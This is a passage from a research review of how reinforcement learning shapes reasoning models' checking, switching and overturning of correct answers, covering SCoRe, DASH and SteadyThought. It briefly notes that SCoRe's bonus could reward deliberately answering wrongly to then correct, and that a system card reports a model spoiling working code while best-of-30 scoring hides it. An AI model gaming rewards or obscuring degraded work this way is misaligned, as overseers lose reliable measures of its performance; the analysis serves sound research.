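The null results on correctness may also come from measuring the wrong effect. A model could use a correctness signal to decide when to stop checking. Strengthening the signal would then make it stop sooner, after wrong answers as well as right ones, which would not improve its reasoning and might even lower accuracy. Researchers could test this by pausing a trace just after a candidate answer, raising or lowering the signal without changing the text, and counting how often the model goes on to write another check.

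A steering test needs random directions of the same strength as a control. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) steered along a direction that predicted errors and along random directions, and neither had any effect. An apparent effect in its pooled results came from mixing types of question with very different error rates.

A simpler comparison that needs no steering would help with overturning in particular. On problems where a model sometimes keeps a right answer and sometimes overturns it, researchers could compare the probe's scores at the moment the model first writes that answer. If the overturned answers score as highly as the kept ones, the model is discarding answers despite a readable sign that they are right. If they score lower, the doubt was already present in the hidden states, and stopping the model when the probe's score is high would not have preserved those answers.

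## Whether training rewards switching over checking

A model might ignore an internal sign that its answer is right because training never rewarded it for using such signs. Reinforcement learning usually scores only the final answer, so a trace that tries ten approaches before reaching the right answer gets the same reward as one that reaches it by working carefully through a single approach. Training may therefore encourage switching as a hedge, while giving no extra reward for patient checking.

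### How switching could pay

The scoring formula that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero (reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation) shows how training could reward switching. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem. Eight stay with one approach, and two of them succeed. The other eight try several approaches, and six succeed. Because half the attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The attempts with one approach average −0.5, and those with several average +0.5. The update makes the text of the successful attempts more likely, including the "alternatively" that introduces each new approach.

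Checking gets no such boost. If a model checks 67 and finds 67 again, its reward stays the same. On an easy problem that all 16 attempts get right, every advantage is zero, so training treats an attempt that restates its answer six times the same as one that stops at once. This may partly explain why models write the most candidate answers on MATH500, the easiest test Kang and colleagues used. A check affects the reward only if it changes the answer, and checking helps on average only if it fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. The earlier estimates for Qwen3-8B imply about one extra right answer for every 120 reflections, which is a weak signal to learn from.

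The hypothesis explains frequent switching better than premature switching. In the toy model with a token budget, a model that left every line after 300 tokens finished none of them and never succeeded. A final-answer reward would penalise that heavily and favour finishing several lines. The penalty for leaving too early would be small only when the timing hardly affects success, as in the version of the toy model where lines vary in length.

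### Why overturning should decline

The same reward also penalises the model whenever it overturns a right answer. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts find 67 and keep it, while one finds 67 and changes it to 51. Each right attempt gets about +0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.9.

Every token in the wrong attempt receives that penalty, including the sound derivation of 67. The same derivation appears in the 15 right attempts, whose credits total +3.9 and cancel the penalty. Only the mistaken second subtraction has a net penalty, because it appears in no right attempt. Over many problems, the model should learn to overturn its earlier results less often.

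But a model can respond to this pressure either by learning to tell good corrections from bad ones or by no longer changing its answers. If its first answers are mostly right, both strategies earn nearly the same reward.

### Training that taught models not to revise

Researchers could test this directly by saving copies of a reasoning model at intervals during reinforcement learning and counting the switches, repairs and overturnings in each copy's traces. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report such counts over the course of training. DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero tracks how often the model writes "wait", but that doesn't show whether the reconsidering helped.

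The closest thing to a series of measurements comes from conventional models that answer twice. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced SCoRe, studied Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 math problems. After its first attempt, the model received a prompt saying that there might be an error and asking it to correct any it found. The researchers first tried fine-tuning the model on revisions it had generated itself.

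| Version of the model | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Problems overturned | Problems repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| Fine-tuned on its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 19.6% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuned on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| The same, plus pairs of two right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
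| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

Showing the model only successful corrections made it overturn more right answers. Adding pairs in which both answers were right stopped it from overturning right answers, but also from correcting wrong ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result. When the researchers rewarded a correct second attempt, both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the second attempt soon rarely gave a different answer. Their explanation is that a model can score equally well on the training problems by revising well or by getting the first attempt right and leaving it alone. Only revising well carries over to new problems, but the reward does not favor it.

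SCoRe has two safeguards against this. In its first stage, the model earns reward for the second attempt only, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can't succeed by perfecting the first attempt, so it has to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (reward for second attempt − reward for first attempt)

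The paper recommends a value of α above 1. With α = 2, the total rewards would be:

| First attempt, then second | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, changing a correct answer to a wrong one earns as much as changing a wrong answer to a correct one. The bonus makes the correction worth 4 points more. It also means that a model would earn more by deliberately answering wrongly and then correcting itself than by answering correctly both times. There's no sign that this happened, since first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

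The share of correct first answers that the model overturned fell from 30% to about 2%. Both safeguards seem to matter. The second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than the first with both, 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus, although on 500 problems removing either one changed the gain by about ten answers. When the researchers trained the model on single answers only, its first attempts were the most accurate of any version (61.8%), but a second attempt lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Before any training, a second attempt had lowered it by 11.2 points, so rewarding single answers may have reduced the harm from revising without making revision useful.

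SCoRe covers one prompted revision by a conventional model, while a reasoning model reconsiders many times inside its trace. Still, the models Kang and colleagues studied behave much as we would expect from this result, since over 90% of their reflections repeat the current answer.

### Reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues compared two MiroMind-M1 reasoning models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. They split each accuracy gain into the part due to better first candidate answers and the part due to later reflection.

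| Model | Gain from first answers | Gain from reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1-RL-7B | +7.7 points | +0.1 points |
| MiroMind-M1-RL-32B | +4.6 points | +0.3 points |

So reinforcement learning made these models better at solving problems but hardly changed how much they gained by reconsidering. If the number of repairs stayed the same, overturnings fell by at most 0.3 points. But better first answers leave fewer mistakes to repair, so repairs and overturnings may both have fallen by similar amounts. The comparison doesn't measure them separately, and it has only a start and an end point. Overturning was also probably uncommon at the start, which left little room for a large improvement.

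### Why overturning could survive training

If the reward discourages overturning, at least four things could explain why models still do it, and they could all operate at once.

#### Credit spread over the whole trace

In the example with 15 right attempts, the penalty on the sound derivation cancelled out because the other attempts contained the same derivation. On hard problems this cancellation often fails. Suppose only one attempt of 16 finds the right answer and then discards it. All 16 are wrong, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the only trace that had the answer.

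Long traces weaken the signal further. GRPO, the algorithm behind the DeepSeek formula, divides each trace's update by the number of tokens in the trace. A wrong trace that wanders for 15,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth as much correction per token as a wrong trace of 1,500.

#### Habits copied from other models' traces

Many open-weight reasoning models were trained on the traces of larger models, so they may have learned to reconsider their answers as well as to do mathematics. Kang and colleagues tested what models learn from such traces. They collected correct traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace at each of its first six candidate answers and had the original model finish its reply from each cut. This gave six training sets with different amounts of reflection.

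They trimmed every set to 28 million tokens. The traces cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 questions, at roughly 4,100 tokens each, and those cut at the sixth covered 3,405, at roughly 8,200 tokens each. They then fine-tuned two conventional models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each set and evaluated them on the five mathematics tests from their trace analysis.

With Qwen3-8B's traces, moving from one candidate to six raised final accuracy by 4.05 points, averaged over the two models. First-answer accuracy accounted for 3.75 points of this and reflection for only 0.3, although the models had fully copied the habit of reconsidering and wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace. The number of tokens before the first answer stayed about the same.

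It is less clear why the first answers improved. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections expose the model to several ways of solving the same problem. That is plausible, since the models did better when trained on half as many questions with more working for each. If so, removing reflections from training traces to save tokens might make a model less accurate.

A second experiment tested whether models learn to repair wrong answers by training on examples of repair. For each of about 6,000 problems, the researchers had two Qwen3-8B traces, one that repaired a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of problems represented by the repairing trace from 0% to 100%. After Llama3.1-8B wrote a wrong candidate answer, its next candidate was right 5.0% of the time when it had trained on no repairing traces and 5.3% when it had trained only on repairing traces.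 For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%. Perhaps the repairs were too small a part of each long trace to have an effect. Imitation also teaches the model to write the wrong answer that comes before the repair.

#### Habits already in the base model

Copying worked examples can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Zero had none and still came to write "wait" more often. In the planted-error experiments described earlier, most of the false alarms (a "wait" after correct work) appeared before reinforcement learning. People often change their minds in ordinary text, and a model can learn the phrasing without learning when doubt is justified.

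#### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, training can directly reward a model for abandoning a correct answer. Suppose the key for the earlier question about integers divisible by 2 or 3 says 51, because whoever wrote it counted the numbers divisible by exactly one of them. An attempt that stops at 67 gets a penalty, and an attempt that reaches 67 and then switches to 51 gets full credit. A few such questions would be easy to miss in a large training set. The effect should be small if errors are rare, because the model has to reach the same wrong answer as the key, though that is much easier on multiple-choice questions.

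### What one developer reports

Developers of closed models can see reasoning traces that outside researchers can't, so even their brief reports are useful. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) has a section on "answer thrashing" in its assessment of the model's welfare. The next section covers emotion-related features (patterns in the model's internal states) that are active during answer thrashing and other reasoning difficulties.

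Anthropic also describes a failure on software tasks that resembles overturning. In tests of whether the model could carry out AI research, Opus 4.6 sometimes kept working on a solution that already worked and introduced bugs late in the process. Anthropic found this through an automated, Claude-based comparison of many test runs. It runs each of these tests 30 times and in most cases reports the best score, so a model could spoil several working solutions without affecting the published result. These tasks are quite different from mathematics traces because they take many steps and produce code that the model can run, but the failure suggests that carrying on past a good answer isn't limited to small open-weight models.

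### Giving each stretch of a trace its own credit

If the trouble is that every token shares one score, a natural remedy is to score parts of the trace separately. *Know When to Stop*, by Lee and colleagues, does this with a method called DASH. It uses the candidate answers in a trace as free labels. A program finds them by looking for phrases such as "the answer is", compares each with the key, and divides the trace into segments that end at each candidate. If A is the trace's ordinary advantage, the credit for a token is

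+|A| × d, if its segment ends in a right answer

−|A| × w, if its segment ends in a wrong answer

The factor d shrinks each time the model reconfirms the same right answer, so each repetition earns less credit. The factor w grows from 1 to at most 3 over the course of a segment that ends in a wrong answer. Tokens before the first candidate answer get the ordinary credit if the trace ends with the right answer, slight positive credit if the model found the right answer and lost it, and none if it never found it.

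Take a trace on the same question that first gives 83, repairs it to 67, confirms 67 and then changes it to 51. If its ordinary advantage is −1.7, the credits are:

| Segment | Ordinary credit per token | Credit with DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Start to 83 | −1.7 | Slightly positive |
| 83 to 67 | −1.7 | +1.7 |
| 67 to 67 | −1.7 | Positive, but below +1.7 |
| 67 to 51 | −1.7 | −1.7, growing to −5.1 |

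DASH also changes the reward for the whole trace. A trace that found the right answer and lost it gets partial credit:

reward = reward for a wrong answer + δ × (1 − tokens after the loss / all tokens)

Here δ sets the size of the partial credit. In the group where one attempt finds the answer and discards it, this credit raises that attempt's score above the other 15, so the advantages are no longer all zero.

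#### Results on accuracy

The main experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 16,500 mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues added DASH both to GRPO and to DR-GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide each update by the length of the trace. For comparison, they also trained one model with GRPO and a bonus for short correct answers.

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
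|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 55.1% | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.7% |
| GRPO | 67.3% | 53.3% | 61.8% | 45.4% | 57.0% |
| GRPO + brevity bonus | 66.5% | 56.6% | 58.5% | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| GRPO + DASH | 68.0% | 52.6% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 57.5% |
| DR-GRPO | 66.7% | 53.3% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| DR-GRPO + DASH | 67.6% | 57.4% | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.5% |

DASH raised the average by 0.5 points with GRPO and by 1.3 with DR-GRPO. Most of the 1.3-point gain comes from MinervaMath, where the model attempted each problem only once.

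The model lost right answers most often on AIME 2025, so DASH should have helped most there. Lee and colleagues report that it did, with a gain of 4.7 points over the untrained model and the best accuracy of any method. But their results table shows gains of only 1.1 and 1.4 points for the two versions with DASH, and DR-GRPO without DASH did better than both. Lee and colleagues also attribute GRPO's lower score on this test to penalising sound reasoning in traces that lost the answer, but the drop is 0.7 points, or about 7 responses out of 960, which chance alone could explain.

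Removing any one of four components from GRPO with DASH lowered average accuracy below that of plain GRPO. Removing the partial credit hurt most, cutting accuracy to 54.6%, which is below the model's score before training. This fits the idea that groups with no right answers teach the model too little, but it also means that scoring the segments separately didn't help without the change in reward.

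DASH gained more over plain GRPO on two other models, 1.5 points on OLMO-3-think-SFT-7B and 4.1 on Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Neither comparison includes DR-GRPO, which on the Nemotron model gained about twice as much over GRPO as DASH did.

#### Counts of self-doubt

Lee and colleagues also counted phrases that signal doubt, averaged over the four tests. The table compares DR-GRPO with and without DASH.

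| Type of phrase | Examples | DR-GRPO | DR-GRPO + DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment, per trace | "alternatively", "dead end" | 1.80 | 1.07 |
| Hedging, per 100 tokens | "wait", "hold on", "not sure" | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Contradiction, per trace | "which is impossible", "can't be right" | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Phrases that signal abandoning a line of reasoning fell by 41%, while average response length changed by no more than 0.03%. This shows that training can change how often a model announces a switch without shortening its responses. The number of actual switches may not have fallen, since models can change course without a stock phrase, as Chen and colleagues found when they suppressed such words during generation.

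Lee and colleagues interpret the rise in contradiction phrases as a good sign, because a model that finds a contradiction can then correct its mistake. In one AIME 2025 problem about circles, the GRPO model tried eight sets of values and ran out of tokens. The DASH model found that a distance was impossible, corrected its misunderstanding of how the circles touch, and solved the problem. The averages only partly support this interpretation. On AIME 2024, contradiction phrases and accuracy both rose, but on AIME 2025, contradiction phrases rose by a third while accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

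The most useful result for the hedging hypothesis is that removing two-fifths of the abandonment phrases changed accuracy by only about a point. If each abandoned line had hurt accuracy much, removing so many of these phrases should have had a larger effect. In Li and colleagues' puzzles, too, abandoning a viable branch mostly wasted tokens.

### Training a model to finish promising thoughts

DASH can only score segments that end in an answer, so it gives no direct credit for finishing a line of reasoning. SteadyThought, by Peng and colleagues, targets underthinking more directly. Its training data come from thoughts that passed the test described earlier, in which the model reached the right answer when it had to continue from them without switching.

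The method detects where one thought ends and another begins using phrases such as "another approach" and the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy. A paragraph break with high entropy on both sides counts as a switch even without such a phrase.

Each promising thought then gives a pair of continuations. The preferred one is the text that the model wrote when forced to finish the thought. The rejected one is everything that followed the switch in the original trace. For a continuation y of a question Q and thought T, let

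s(y) = log probability of y given Q and T, divided by the number of tokens in y

The training loss is

loss = −log σ(β × s(preferred) − β × s(rejected) − γ)

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference, and γ is the margin by which the preferred text should win. For the smallest model, β was 2 and γ was 1.

Suppose the model starts with s = −0.5 for finishing and −0.4 for switching, so switching is slightly more natural for it. The expression in brackets is −1.2 and the loss is 1.46. If training moves the two values to −0.3 and −1.0, the expression rises to 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.51. Without dividing by length, the comparison would depend mostly on length, because a long text almost always has a lower total probability than a short one.

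#### Token savings and accuracy

Peng and colleagues trained four models on pairs built from 1,051 olympiad-level responses per model. They tested the models on three mathematics tests (MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GSM8K) and one set of programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The last column averages only the mathematics scores.

| Model | Tokens saved | Average accuracy gain | Gain on mathematics alone |
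|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30.0% | +1.85 points | +1.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.5% | +4.00 points | +1.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.3% | +2.30 points | +1.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.4% | +2.93 points | +2.8 points |

The largest saving on a single test was 63.8%, for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. That model also had the largest average gain, but most of it came from an 11.4-point rise on LiveCodeBench, where its score before training was probably unusually low. The gains on mathematics were modest and fairly consistent across models.

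#### Persistence or brevity

These results could mean that the models learned to stay with a good line of reasoning, or that they learned to write less, which would help under the 14,336-token limit that Peng and colleagues set for every response.

Several features of the training data favour brevity. The preferred continuation was usually much shorter than the rejected one. The rejected continuation could still end in the right answer, so some pairs probably taught the model only that a shorter route to that answer is better. When the researchers forced the model to finish a thought, they suppressed "check", "verify" and "again" as well as "alternatively", so the preferred texts contain less checking as well as less switching.

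In the paper's example of a repaired trace, the original error looks more like a failure to stop than a failure to persist. Qwen3-8B had to find three numbers that make one polynomial a factor of another. Before training, it was testing the correct values, 6, 31 and −1, by its tenth thought at the latest, but it wrote 11 thoughts and hit the token limit without answering. After training, it gave the correct answer in four thoughts and 7,413 tokens.

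The best evidence that shorter output alone doesn't explain SteadyThought's gains comes from fine-tuning the same 1.5B model to imitate the preferred continuations, without the rejected ones. On MATH-500, the imitation model wrote about as little as the SteadyThought model (2,661 tokens against 2,691), but imitation lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 78.0%, while SteadyThought raised it to 83.6%. On AIME 2024, imitation lowered accuracy from 27.5% to 20.8%, while SteadyThought raised it to 30.8%.

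Peng and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could still abandon a bad line. When started from a wrong first thought, Qwen3-8B recovered 26.6% of the time after training, up from 23.5%, and the 1.5B model recovered 20.3% of the time, up from 13.2%. This is good evidence that the models didn't learn to persist blindly. It is weaker evidence about brevity, because the continuations were about 30% shorter after training, so more of them probably finished within the limit.

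Other tests don't distinguish between the two explanations either. After training only on English mathematics, the models used 38% to 58% fewer tokens on Chinese exam questions and scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher. They probably hadn't merely learned to avoid certain English words, but a general habit of writing less would carry over to Chinese just as well.

Two experiments would give a clearer answer. One is to train on pairs in which the preferred and rejected continuations have the same length and differ only in the choice to stay or switch. The other is to run the forced-continuation test on the trained models' own traces. Peng and colleagues report that these models switch less often, including on problems they solved both before and after training. But that count includes justified switches, so it doesn't show whether the models now abandon fewer thoughts that would have worked.
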